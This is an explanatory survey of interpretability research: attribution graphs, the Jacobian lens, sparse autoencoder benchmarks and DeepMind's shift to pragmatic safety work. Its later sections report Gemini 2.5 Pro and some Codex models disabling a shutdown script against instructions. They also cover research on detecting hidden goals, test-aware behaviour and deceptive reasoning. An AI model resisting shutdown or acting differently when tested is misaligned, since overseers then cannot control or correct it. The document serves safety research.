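Suppose an output gets 75% of its input from one latent and 25% from an error term, and the latent gets 60% of its input from a token and 40% from another error term. The token's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The remaining 0.55 comes from error terms, which nobody can interpret. The researchers use the token's share, 0.45 here, as one measure of how complete a graph is. A more lenient measure, called completeness, gives partial credit when only some steps of a path are understood.

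Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was as follows:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person then labels each remaining latent by reading the texts on which it fires, and groups latents with similar roles. This step is slow and subjective. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automated method covered all the kinds of groups they needed.

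The finished graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen groups of latents in the original model and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Changes in the output are more informative than changes in the latents, because the procedure guarantees some of the agreement among latents. Across many pairs of latents, the earlier latent's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the later latent of removing the earlier one.

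### How Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. In one example, they asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph backwards from "rabbit" and found that the important latents were active on the line break before the second line began. Latents on the word "it" activated latents for words that rhyme with "it", and these activated latents for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate latents then promoted the output "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to write the line without preparation and select a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

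A second graph, for the word "like", showed the "rabbit" latents promoting latents for comparisons, so the planned ending affected the words before it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

They then suppressed both candidates and strengthened a latent for "green" at each token in turn. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break, which is hard to explain if the model picks its rhyme at the end of the line. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they inserted a latent for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. One line that had ended with "peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

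These interventions took place in Haiku itself, so the finding doesn't rest on the replacement model alone. The finding doesn't show how often Haiku plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder had no latents for those words.

Anthropic's researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say they selected their published cases from the successes. Even in those cases, they say, the graph captures only a small part of the mechanism. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode jointly published replications and extensions of the work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

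### Where the graphs fail

The largest gap is that the graphs don't explain attention patterns. The researchers hold these patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head (one unit of an attention layer) attends to what followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph only shows that "Sally" appeared earlier and the model repeated it. Researchers had understood this attention mechanism for years, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see their result as a step backwards. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to latents that mark the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

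Error terms can also hide all of the computation that researchers want to explain. When the researchers asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder had probably learned little about text like this. The method is likely to be weakest on unusual inputs, which are the ones safety researchers would most like to explain.

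The graphs also leave out inactive latents. Haiku has "can't answer" latents, which are suppressed by latents for well-known people. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" latents were off. They found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

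One limit of bigger dictionaries is feature splitting, in which latents become narrower than the concept a researcher cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents became less general as the transcoder grew.

In feature absorption, a narrow latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for American cities might activate on all of them except New York and Los Angeles. The L1 penalty in the SAE loss encourages this. Suppose "New York" contains two perpendicular features of strength 1, one for being an American city and one for being New York. Separate latents have a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is lower. But the latent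 for American cities then doesn't activate on New York, and anyone using it to detect American cities would miss that one.

Labels can be wrong even when the latents are good. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that computed its last digit, using a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Arithmetic is unusual because researchers can test a latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. This test revealed numerous mistakes in the labels they had chosen from reading ordinary text. For example, they had labeled the "6 plus 9" latent as "the sum ends in 5". They remark that the problem must be worse for subtle differences in refusal, where no such complete test exists.

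Graphs for single prompts also fall far short of explaining how a model works in general. The transcoder provides fixed weights between latents, but millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly all of them have some connection. Many of the strongest connections have no effect because they join latents that are never active together. Olah and colleagues later studied this interference in a toy model.

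Ameisen and colleagues filtered these connections by multiplying each weight by

E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Each fixed weight between two latents is multiplied by the average activation of the earlier latent, weighted by how active the later one is, so a large weight between latents that never occur together becomes zero. This also removes an important connection when one latent always suppresses another. The fixed weights also leave out any effect that passes through attention. Most of the connections within addition problems made sense, but the researchers generally found those elsewhere difficult to understand.

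Finally, the local replacement model responds to changes differently from the original model. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful account of how the model works.

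### Anthropic's methods in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic no longer relied on sparse dictionaries alone. Its general reason for studying models' internals doesn't depend on any particular tool. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the lack of understanding of AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in a passage that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes. The case for sparse dictionaries was more pragmatic. Ameisen and colleagues considered them an imperfect way of finding features, but thought the resulting features were interpretable enough to justify building circuits from them. They also expected researchers to develop better methods than cross-layer transcoders.

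In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic that doesn't train a dictionary. It is meant to find the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream at one token would change the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones. Averaging these derivatives over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J per layer. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general disposition to mention a concept from whatever it is doing with the concept on one prompt.

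For an activation vector h, the lens then computes

softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's own matrix for turning final vectors into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies W directly, which works well in late layers but not in early ones.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to calculate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model named rugby.

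The lens covers only a small part of what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the vectors that combine only a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. For single concepts, the median share was 6–7%. Yet when the researchers used only this part of a concept's vector to swap one answer for another, the new answer reached the model's top five in 59% of trials. When they used the remaining 93% or so, scaled to the same size, it did so in 5%. This is also a reason to be cautious about the variance figures for SAEs, because a dictionary might omit the component that determines what the model reports and still score nearly as well.

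However, a model cannot report most of what it does. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says that Claude still conversed normally when researchers suppressed its J-space, but lost higher-order abilities. An SAE or transcoder should in principle also cover the automatic processing that continues without the J-space, such as grammar and the recall of simple facts.

The new method resembles dictionary learning in some ways. Gurnee and colleagues still describe activations as sums of a few features from a large set, and they treat the lens directions as a subset of those features. To list the concepts in an activation, they use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a few directions that add up to a given vector. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had chosen the SAE over this kind of step-by-step search. But the dictionary now comes from the model's vocabulary and derivatives,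 so researchers don't have to train it on billions of activations or guess what its entries mean.

In their comparison of techniques, they group the lens with the logit lens and similar methods. Barez and colleagues likewise discuss it with methods for reading intermediate representations, separately from SAEs and transcoders. It is better understood as an addition to Anthropic's tools than as a replacement for attribution graphs, which trace how one feature leads to another.

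The researchers also present the lens as a tool for safety audits. In tests of Claude's behaviour, it showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that the model's output didn't mention. In a model trained to write malicious programs, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Such words are quick to read, but they are clues that still need testing by intervention. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

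## The tests that led Google DeepMind to cut back sparse autoencoder research

In March 2025, while Anthropic was building attribution graphs out of sparse dictionaries, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was cutting back its research on SAEs. A much simpler method had outperformed SAEs when the team compared them on a practical task, and other researchers had reported similar results on other tasks.

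### What DeepMind had invested by 2024

In 2024, Google DeepMind named two main goals for its mechanistic interpretability team: scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on how SAEs work. The early results were mixed. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes an attempt to improve steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. An existing method made GPT-2 XL angrier by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and on "Calm". The team used an SAE to split the "Anger" activations into latents and found one that clearly stood for anger. Adding only that latent's direction produced more angry text for the same damage to the model's predictions. The approach failed on a vector that made the model talk about weddings, which worked much worse when the researchers kept only the latents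 they could interpret.

The team also redesigned the SAE itself. The L1 penalty in the original design makes every strength too small. Suppose an activation vector contains one feature at strength a, and the dictionary already contains that feature's direction. The SAE then chooses the strength f that minimises

(a − f)² + λf

which is f = a − λ/2. For a = 2 and λ = 0.5, the SAE reports 1.75 instead of 2. A penalty on the *number* of active latents doesn't have this effect. It adds λ once if the latent fires at all, so the best choice is f = a when a² is larger than λ, and zero otherwise.

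DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs, from July 2024, use such a penalty together with a new activation function:

JumpReLU(v) = v if v ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent learns its own threshold, and any value above it passes through unchanged. Neither the count of active latents nor the threshold provides a usable gradient, so training relies on approximate gradients. The team's Gated SAEs, from May 2024, dealt with the same shrinkage by computing whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

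Later in 2024, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 language models, with dictionaries of up to about a million latents. This let researchers outside DeepMind test SAEs on a capable model without paying to train their own. Most of the negative results below come from tests of these SAEs.

### Why reconstruction error was a poor guide

Researchers usually compared SAE designs by training them to the same average number of active latents and checking which rebuilt the activations most accurately. They also measured how much worse the model's predictions became when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. For the GPT-2 XL SAE, this raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing the activations with zeros raised it to more than 10. The SAE therefore avoided about 97.5% of the increase caused by zeroing. But most of its latents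 were dead, and the team didn't consider it particularly good.

SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check them against. In 2024, Google DeepMind had already said that it had no good way to compare two SAEs apart from slow manual analysis.

A better score can even come with worse latents. Feature absorption lowers the sparsity penalty while turning a general latent into an unreliable detector. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the team's March 2025 post, describe another case. The average number of active latents is the sum of how often each latent fires, so two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens incur the same sparsity penalty as one that fires on 19.9% and one that fires on 0.1%. JumpReLU SAEs learned some latents that fired on more than a tenth of all tokens and often had no clear meaning. An extra penalty on the square of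 each latent's frequency removed most of them. Reconstruction got slightly worse, so anyone choosing by reconstruction error would have kept the uninterpretable latents. But the remaining latents were about as interpretable as before or more so, once the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fired.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on classification tasks and compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) point to the same pattern in SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests. On most of its practical tasks, newer designs don't consistently do better, even though their reconstructions have improved.

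Automated interpretability scores, which rate how well a written explanation predicts when a latent fires, have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended a control experiment that Bricken and colleagues had run on a one-layer model. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, SAEs for the trained and random models had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction errors, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to about chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. So the explanations captured something real, but it could be a property of the text, a possibility Bricken and colleagues had already raised.

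Heap and colleagues did find that latents in random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. One would expect this if the trained models' latents captured more abstract concepts. The result suggests that SAEs pick up some of what a model has learned, but that the usual scores don't measure it.

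Smith and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on a downstream task, meaning one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They hoped that SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as detecting whether a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. They reasoned that SAEs on course to do that should already make possible something that was difficult without them.

### The harmful-intent experiment

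The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, to harmful prompts. They also wrapped harmful-looking text in innocent requests, such as counting its words.

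To test generalisation, they trained on some datasets, jailbreaks and innocent requests and kept others back:

| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful requests), Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a computer-generated suffix | Two others |
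| Innocent requests | Count the words; ignore one item in a list of instructions | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few chosen latents. The researchers applied both at layer 20, where probing worked most reliably, and usually took the highest value over all tokens in the prompt.

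A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data: noise, which doesn't carry over even to new examples of the same sort; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the training datasets but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which should hold everywhere. A linear probe can combine thousands of numbers, so it can easily pick up subtle spurious correlations. Smith and colleagues predicted that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be more likely to find the true signal. They thought it might outperform the linear probe on unfamiliar datasets, but didn't expect it to do so on the training datasets.

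The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

Probes that used a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Adding more latents solved that problem. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that about 20 were needed, but their detailed results show most of the gap closing with as few as five. The probes with more latents were almost perfect on new prompts from the training datasets. On the out-of-distribution set they were clearly worse than the linear probe, which is the opposite of the prediction.

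The SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because of their training data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies, so they might have lacked latents for concepts that matter mainly in conversations. The team fine-tuned the SAEs on real chat data and also trained new ones on it from scratch. Both sets outperformed the original SAEs by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only around half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the harmful-intent prompts themselves to the SAEs' training data made no significant difference.

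In a further test, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, rather than on selected latents, and compared it with a probe on the original activations.

| | Drop on training set | Drop on test set from the same datasets | Drop out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

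With the original SAE, a drop of 0.048 means the probe misranks about one pair in 20 on unfamiliar prompts, instead of at most about one in 1,000. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, but this hardly affected the probe's rankings until the prompts changed.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. Or the dictionary may represent spurious correlations as cleanly as the true signal, so making a probe sparse wouldn't favor the signal. The loss from reconstruction shows that imperfect SAEs are part of the cause, but the experiment can't fully separate the explanations.

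The test was also too easy to show an advantage for SAEs. The linear probe scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have done noticeably better. The SAE probes' failure to match it still counts against them, but a harder task would have been more informative about whether SAEs ever have an advantage. The practical case for linear probes is more secure. They take little compute, and the team expected that developers could already use them in many ways to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour.

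### What the SAEs revealed about the data

SAEs did help the team find flaws in the data for its own experiment. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They removed this difference and other formatting differences, such as some prompts ending in brackets.

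Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the same shortcuts and generalised worse. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this put SAEs at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. But simpler methods could probably have found the problems. A linear probe is a direction, so researchers can run it over a large collection of ordinary text and read the passages where it scores highest. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for a dataset of human and AI-written text. An SAE latent had led them to suspect that the labels could be predicted from punctuation, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The linear probe also responded most strongly to punctuation.

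In their companion post, Kantamneni and Engels still credit SAEs with making such problems considerably easier to find, because the latents already had labels and a website for browsing them. They also think their simpler method would miss a shortcut that was only the second or third most important influence on the probe, whereas an SAE lists several influences separately.

### Probing on 113 datasets

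Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the result held for other concepts. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and they repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a different collection of SAEs.

The researchers tested what SAEs add to the methods a practitioner already has. For each task, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activations, picked the best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They then added SAE probes to the pool and repeated the procedure. The change in the test score is the benefit of having SAEs available. Trying many SAEs and reporting only the best one would have made SAEs look better than they are.

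With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, because SAEs lose information and ordinary probes work well when data is plentiful. They expected SAEs to help in harder conditions:

- *Scarce data:* between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Unbalanced data:* positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the total.
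- *Wrong labels:* up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- *Changed inputs:* eight tasks whose test examples differed from the training data, for instance in language.

SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of them. (For wrong labels and changed inputs, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, because the validation data would have been misleading.)

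One latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score dropped to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent had fired in several languages, but researchers can't tell from a label like "mentions of living rooms" whether a latent will work in more than one language.

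The study also re-examined a positive result from Anthropic, whose researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. Their SAE probe used each latent's highest value over the whole prompt, while most probes look only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared last-token probes with each other, SAEs won on 2.2% of datasets. When they let only the SAE probe use the whole prompt, it won on 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probe a way to use the whole prompt too, by computing

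Σₜ softmaxₜ(xₜ · q) (xₜ · v)

where xₜ is the activation vector at token t, the learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector v scores its content. The SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage had come from seeing more of the prompt.

SAEs did have an advantage in one comparison, which used a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The predictions of a single latent for ungrammatical text repeatedly differed from the official labels, and many of those labels looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Where the official label was apparently wrong, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, even though the two were about equally accurate overall. A latent learned without labels can't copy mistakes in them, although logistic regression could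 also be used to find many of the errors.

### Steering, unlearning and detecting deception

Probing only reads a model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether SAEs can control what a model writes. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the researchers took 500 concepts from the labels an automated system had given to Gemma Scope latents. A language model then generated 144 training examples per concept for the methods that needed them.

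In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model gave the answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a method gets no credit for inserting the concept into nonsense.

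| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
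| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model for the concept was by far the best way to steer it. SAEs also did worse than the difference between two averages, which takes almost no computation. The linear probe was among the best detectors but was even worse at steering than the SAEs, so the direction that detects a concept may not be the one that produces it.

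Wu and colleagues warn that the poor results are at least partly due to the labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract meanings. Their detection results support this. When they ignored the labels and picked the latent that best matched the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering didn't improve, which may mean that the choice of latent matters less for steering or that this method of choosing doesn't suit it.

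Two further negative results concern safety more directly. In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons by holding related latents at fixed values. According to a summary by Kantamneni and colleagues, this worked less well than existing unlearning methods. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried using SAE probes to detect deceptive behaviour, and Smith and colleagues report that ordinary linear probes did better there too.

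These studies are not fully independent of one another. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, a senior member of the DeepMind team, also co-wrote the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the unlearning study and the harmful-intent experiment. The AxBench researchers were mainly at Stanford, but they also used the Gemma Scope SAEs. A flaw specific to those SAEs would have affected most of the evidence, though the repetition on Llama makes it unlikely that such a flaw explains all the results.

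### Where SAEs did help

Before 2025, a few studies had found SAEs useful in practice. In one, SAEs were better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce. In another, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues studied a classifier of people's biographies that relied on gender. They identified the SAE latents related to gender and removed their influence, without needing data that separated gender from the property the classifier was meant to detect.

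Marks and colleagues also ran an auditing game, in which investigators tried to discover a goal that other researchers had trained into a model. SAEs were among the tools that helped them find it. The game is closer to what safety researchers want to do than most of the tests above, because the investigators didn't know what they were looking for and so couldn't train a probe for it.

Simpler methods later worked well in some of these cases too. In a discussion below the DeepMind post, Marks reported that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs in the auditing game. For the biographies, deleting words that indicate gender worked well. The successes were therefore weaker evidence for SAEs than they had first appeared, though Marks still thought the approach sound in principle because a harder problem might have no such shortcut.

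### Deprioritised, not abandoned

Smith and colleagues announced that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs. The team would keep using SAEs as one tool among others, and it later released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2.

The DeepMind team said that SAEs and related methods such as transcoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. They explicitly denied that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, but they suspected that the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs. That investment had made most sense while researchers could hope that a little more work would make models easy to understand in general.

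The team recommended that researchers still working on SAEs spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. It saw Matryoshka SAEs as a promising example, because they made a fairly small change to the training loss that seemed to reduce feature absorption substantially. The team would consider returning to SAE research if someone made significant progress on the core problems, or if it found an important and tractable direction itself. In the meantime, it planned to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

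### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

Marks accepted the results but disagreed with the team's conclusions. He thought the sparse probing experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how well an SAE decomposes activations. That hypothesis could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs, so even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe.

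A linear probe can outperform a probe on a few SAE latents even when the SAE is perfect. Suppose harmful intent is the sum of 100 independent concepts that matter equally, and a perfect SAE has one latent for each. A probe restricted to 20 latents then has a correlation of only √(20/100), or about 0.45, with the true answer. A linear probe does better because it can use all 100 concepts.

Marks would have preferred a test in which people read the latents' labels and decide which latents a classifier may use. That test would depend on people understanding the latents, whereas the DeepMind experiment used the SAE only to restrict the probe. He also argued that a linear probe used purely as a classifier isn't an interpretability method. On that view, the probe's success suggests that interpretability is less necessary than researchers had thought, and isn't evidence against SAEs in particular.

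Nanda replied that the harmful-intent experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed. SAEs had also shown many problems, such as feature absorption, missing features and latents that often fail to fire when they should. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things and suggesting hypotheses. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should be easier to find good uses for them.

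He still thought the experiment was some evidence against SAEs, whatever the reason they failed, because if the case for them is that they are useful, they should help detect harmful intent. He would have been satisfied with an SAE probe that came close to the linear probe, but a clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

Marks is right about the sparse probes, but his objection doesn't apply to the steering and unlearning studies, which didn't use them, or to the probe on the full reconstruction. That probe could use everything the SAE had preserved and still lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, which wouldn't have happened with a perfect decomposition. Nanda's broader argument is therefore stronger than the experiment that prompted it, if SAEs are judged by their usefulness today.

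People disagreed partly because they had hoped for different things from SAEs. Another participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which help people explore data without revealing its true structure. Marks agreed and said he had always treated SAEs this way. He recognised that many others had hoped for the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted in 2022, and he thought those people had good reason to lower their expectations.

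### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 help assess whether the team was right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) complemented the control by Heap and colleagues. They left the language model intact and made part of the SAE random, either the directions of its latents or the pattern in which they fire. These partly random SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

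This strengthens the case against the usual measures, and it affects good results as much as bad ones. If an SAE scores 0.90 for interpretability, very little of that score may come from what it has learned. Trained SAEs may still learn something that these tests are too weak to detect.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reverse the AxBench result. They suspected that the labels had caused it, so they replaced them. They took posts from 11 forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that fired often on posts with a given tag and seldom on others. After removing rare tags and latents with little estimated effect on the model's output, they kept up to 50 of the best matches between a latent and a tag for each forum. They then repeated the steering test, tuning the strength separately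 for each latent.

On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though prompting remained better. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried 100 random latents with the old labels, they got roughly the same weak results as Wu and colleagues, so the original measurement seems to have been sound. Their other results differed because of which latents they used and how they labelled them. Filtering latents by their estimated effect on the output helped only modestly, which suggests that accurately labelled latents often influence the model as their labels imply.

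However, the comparison with LoRA is uneven because the studies tested different kinds of concepts. Wu and colleagues tested LoRA on concepts sampled from a long list, many of them obscure. Jørgensen and Hansen tested SAEs on fairly common topics, chosen because the dictionary contained a latent that matched them well. Simpler topics also made prompting more successful. Jørgensen and Hansen's study shows that some Gemma Scope latents are good at steering, but the SAE may not have a latent for the particular concept someone needs to control.

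## What Google DeepMind did instead

Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted effort from SAE research to practical safety problems rather than to interpretable training. These problems include working out why a model misbehaved and whether a safety test still measures what it should. The team uses whatever method works, even one that never looks inside the model. It explained the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where it gave up its earlier goal of completely reverse-engineering networks.

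### A distant goal, a test and the simplest method

The team ultimately wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Nobody can experiment on such systems yet, so the team picks a smaller goal toward that aim, which it calls a North Star, and measures progress with a "proxy task" on existing models.

For example, developers will want to know whether future models are safe, but tests can't show this if models behave differently while being tested. One North Star is therefore to stop models from doing this. A matching proxy task is to take a current model that behaves better during tests and suppress the difference. Proxy tasks resemble the downstream tasks in the team's SAE experiments, but they must also be relevant to an important safety goal, because a method can succeed at a practical task without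 helping with anything important.

Proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore asks whether success on a task would be convincing evidence of progress toward the goal, and picks another task if not.

Researchers may also start from curiosity if they set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a prediction that tests what they found. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that most research directions aren't fruitful, so researchers need a way to drop those quickly. The prediction should be about the model's behaviour. The team considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than "this latent seems to represent being tested".

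In both kinds of project, researchers try the simplest methods first. The team did this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's most capable models, sometimes resisted being shut down. When the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a series of maths problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They never needed to examine its activations. The explanation may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

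### Why the team stopped aiming for complete understanding

Some of the team's reasons concern changes in AI. Recent models show behaviour that safety researchers could previously only theorise about, such as recognising when they are being tested, so researchers have more realistic problems to work on. These models also reason at length and use tools over many steps, which makes it harder to explain their computations completely.

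The team was also disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. The team says that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether SAEs could provide a readable description of any activation. It had made reconstructions more accurate, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be.

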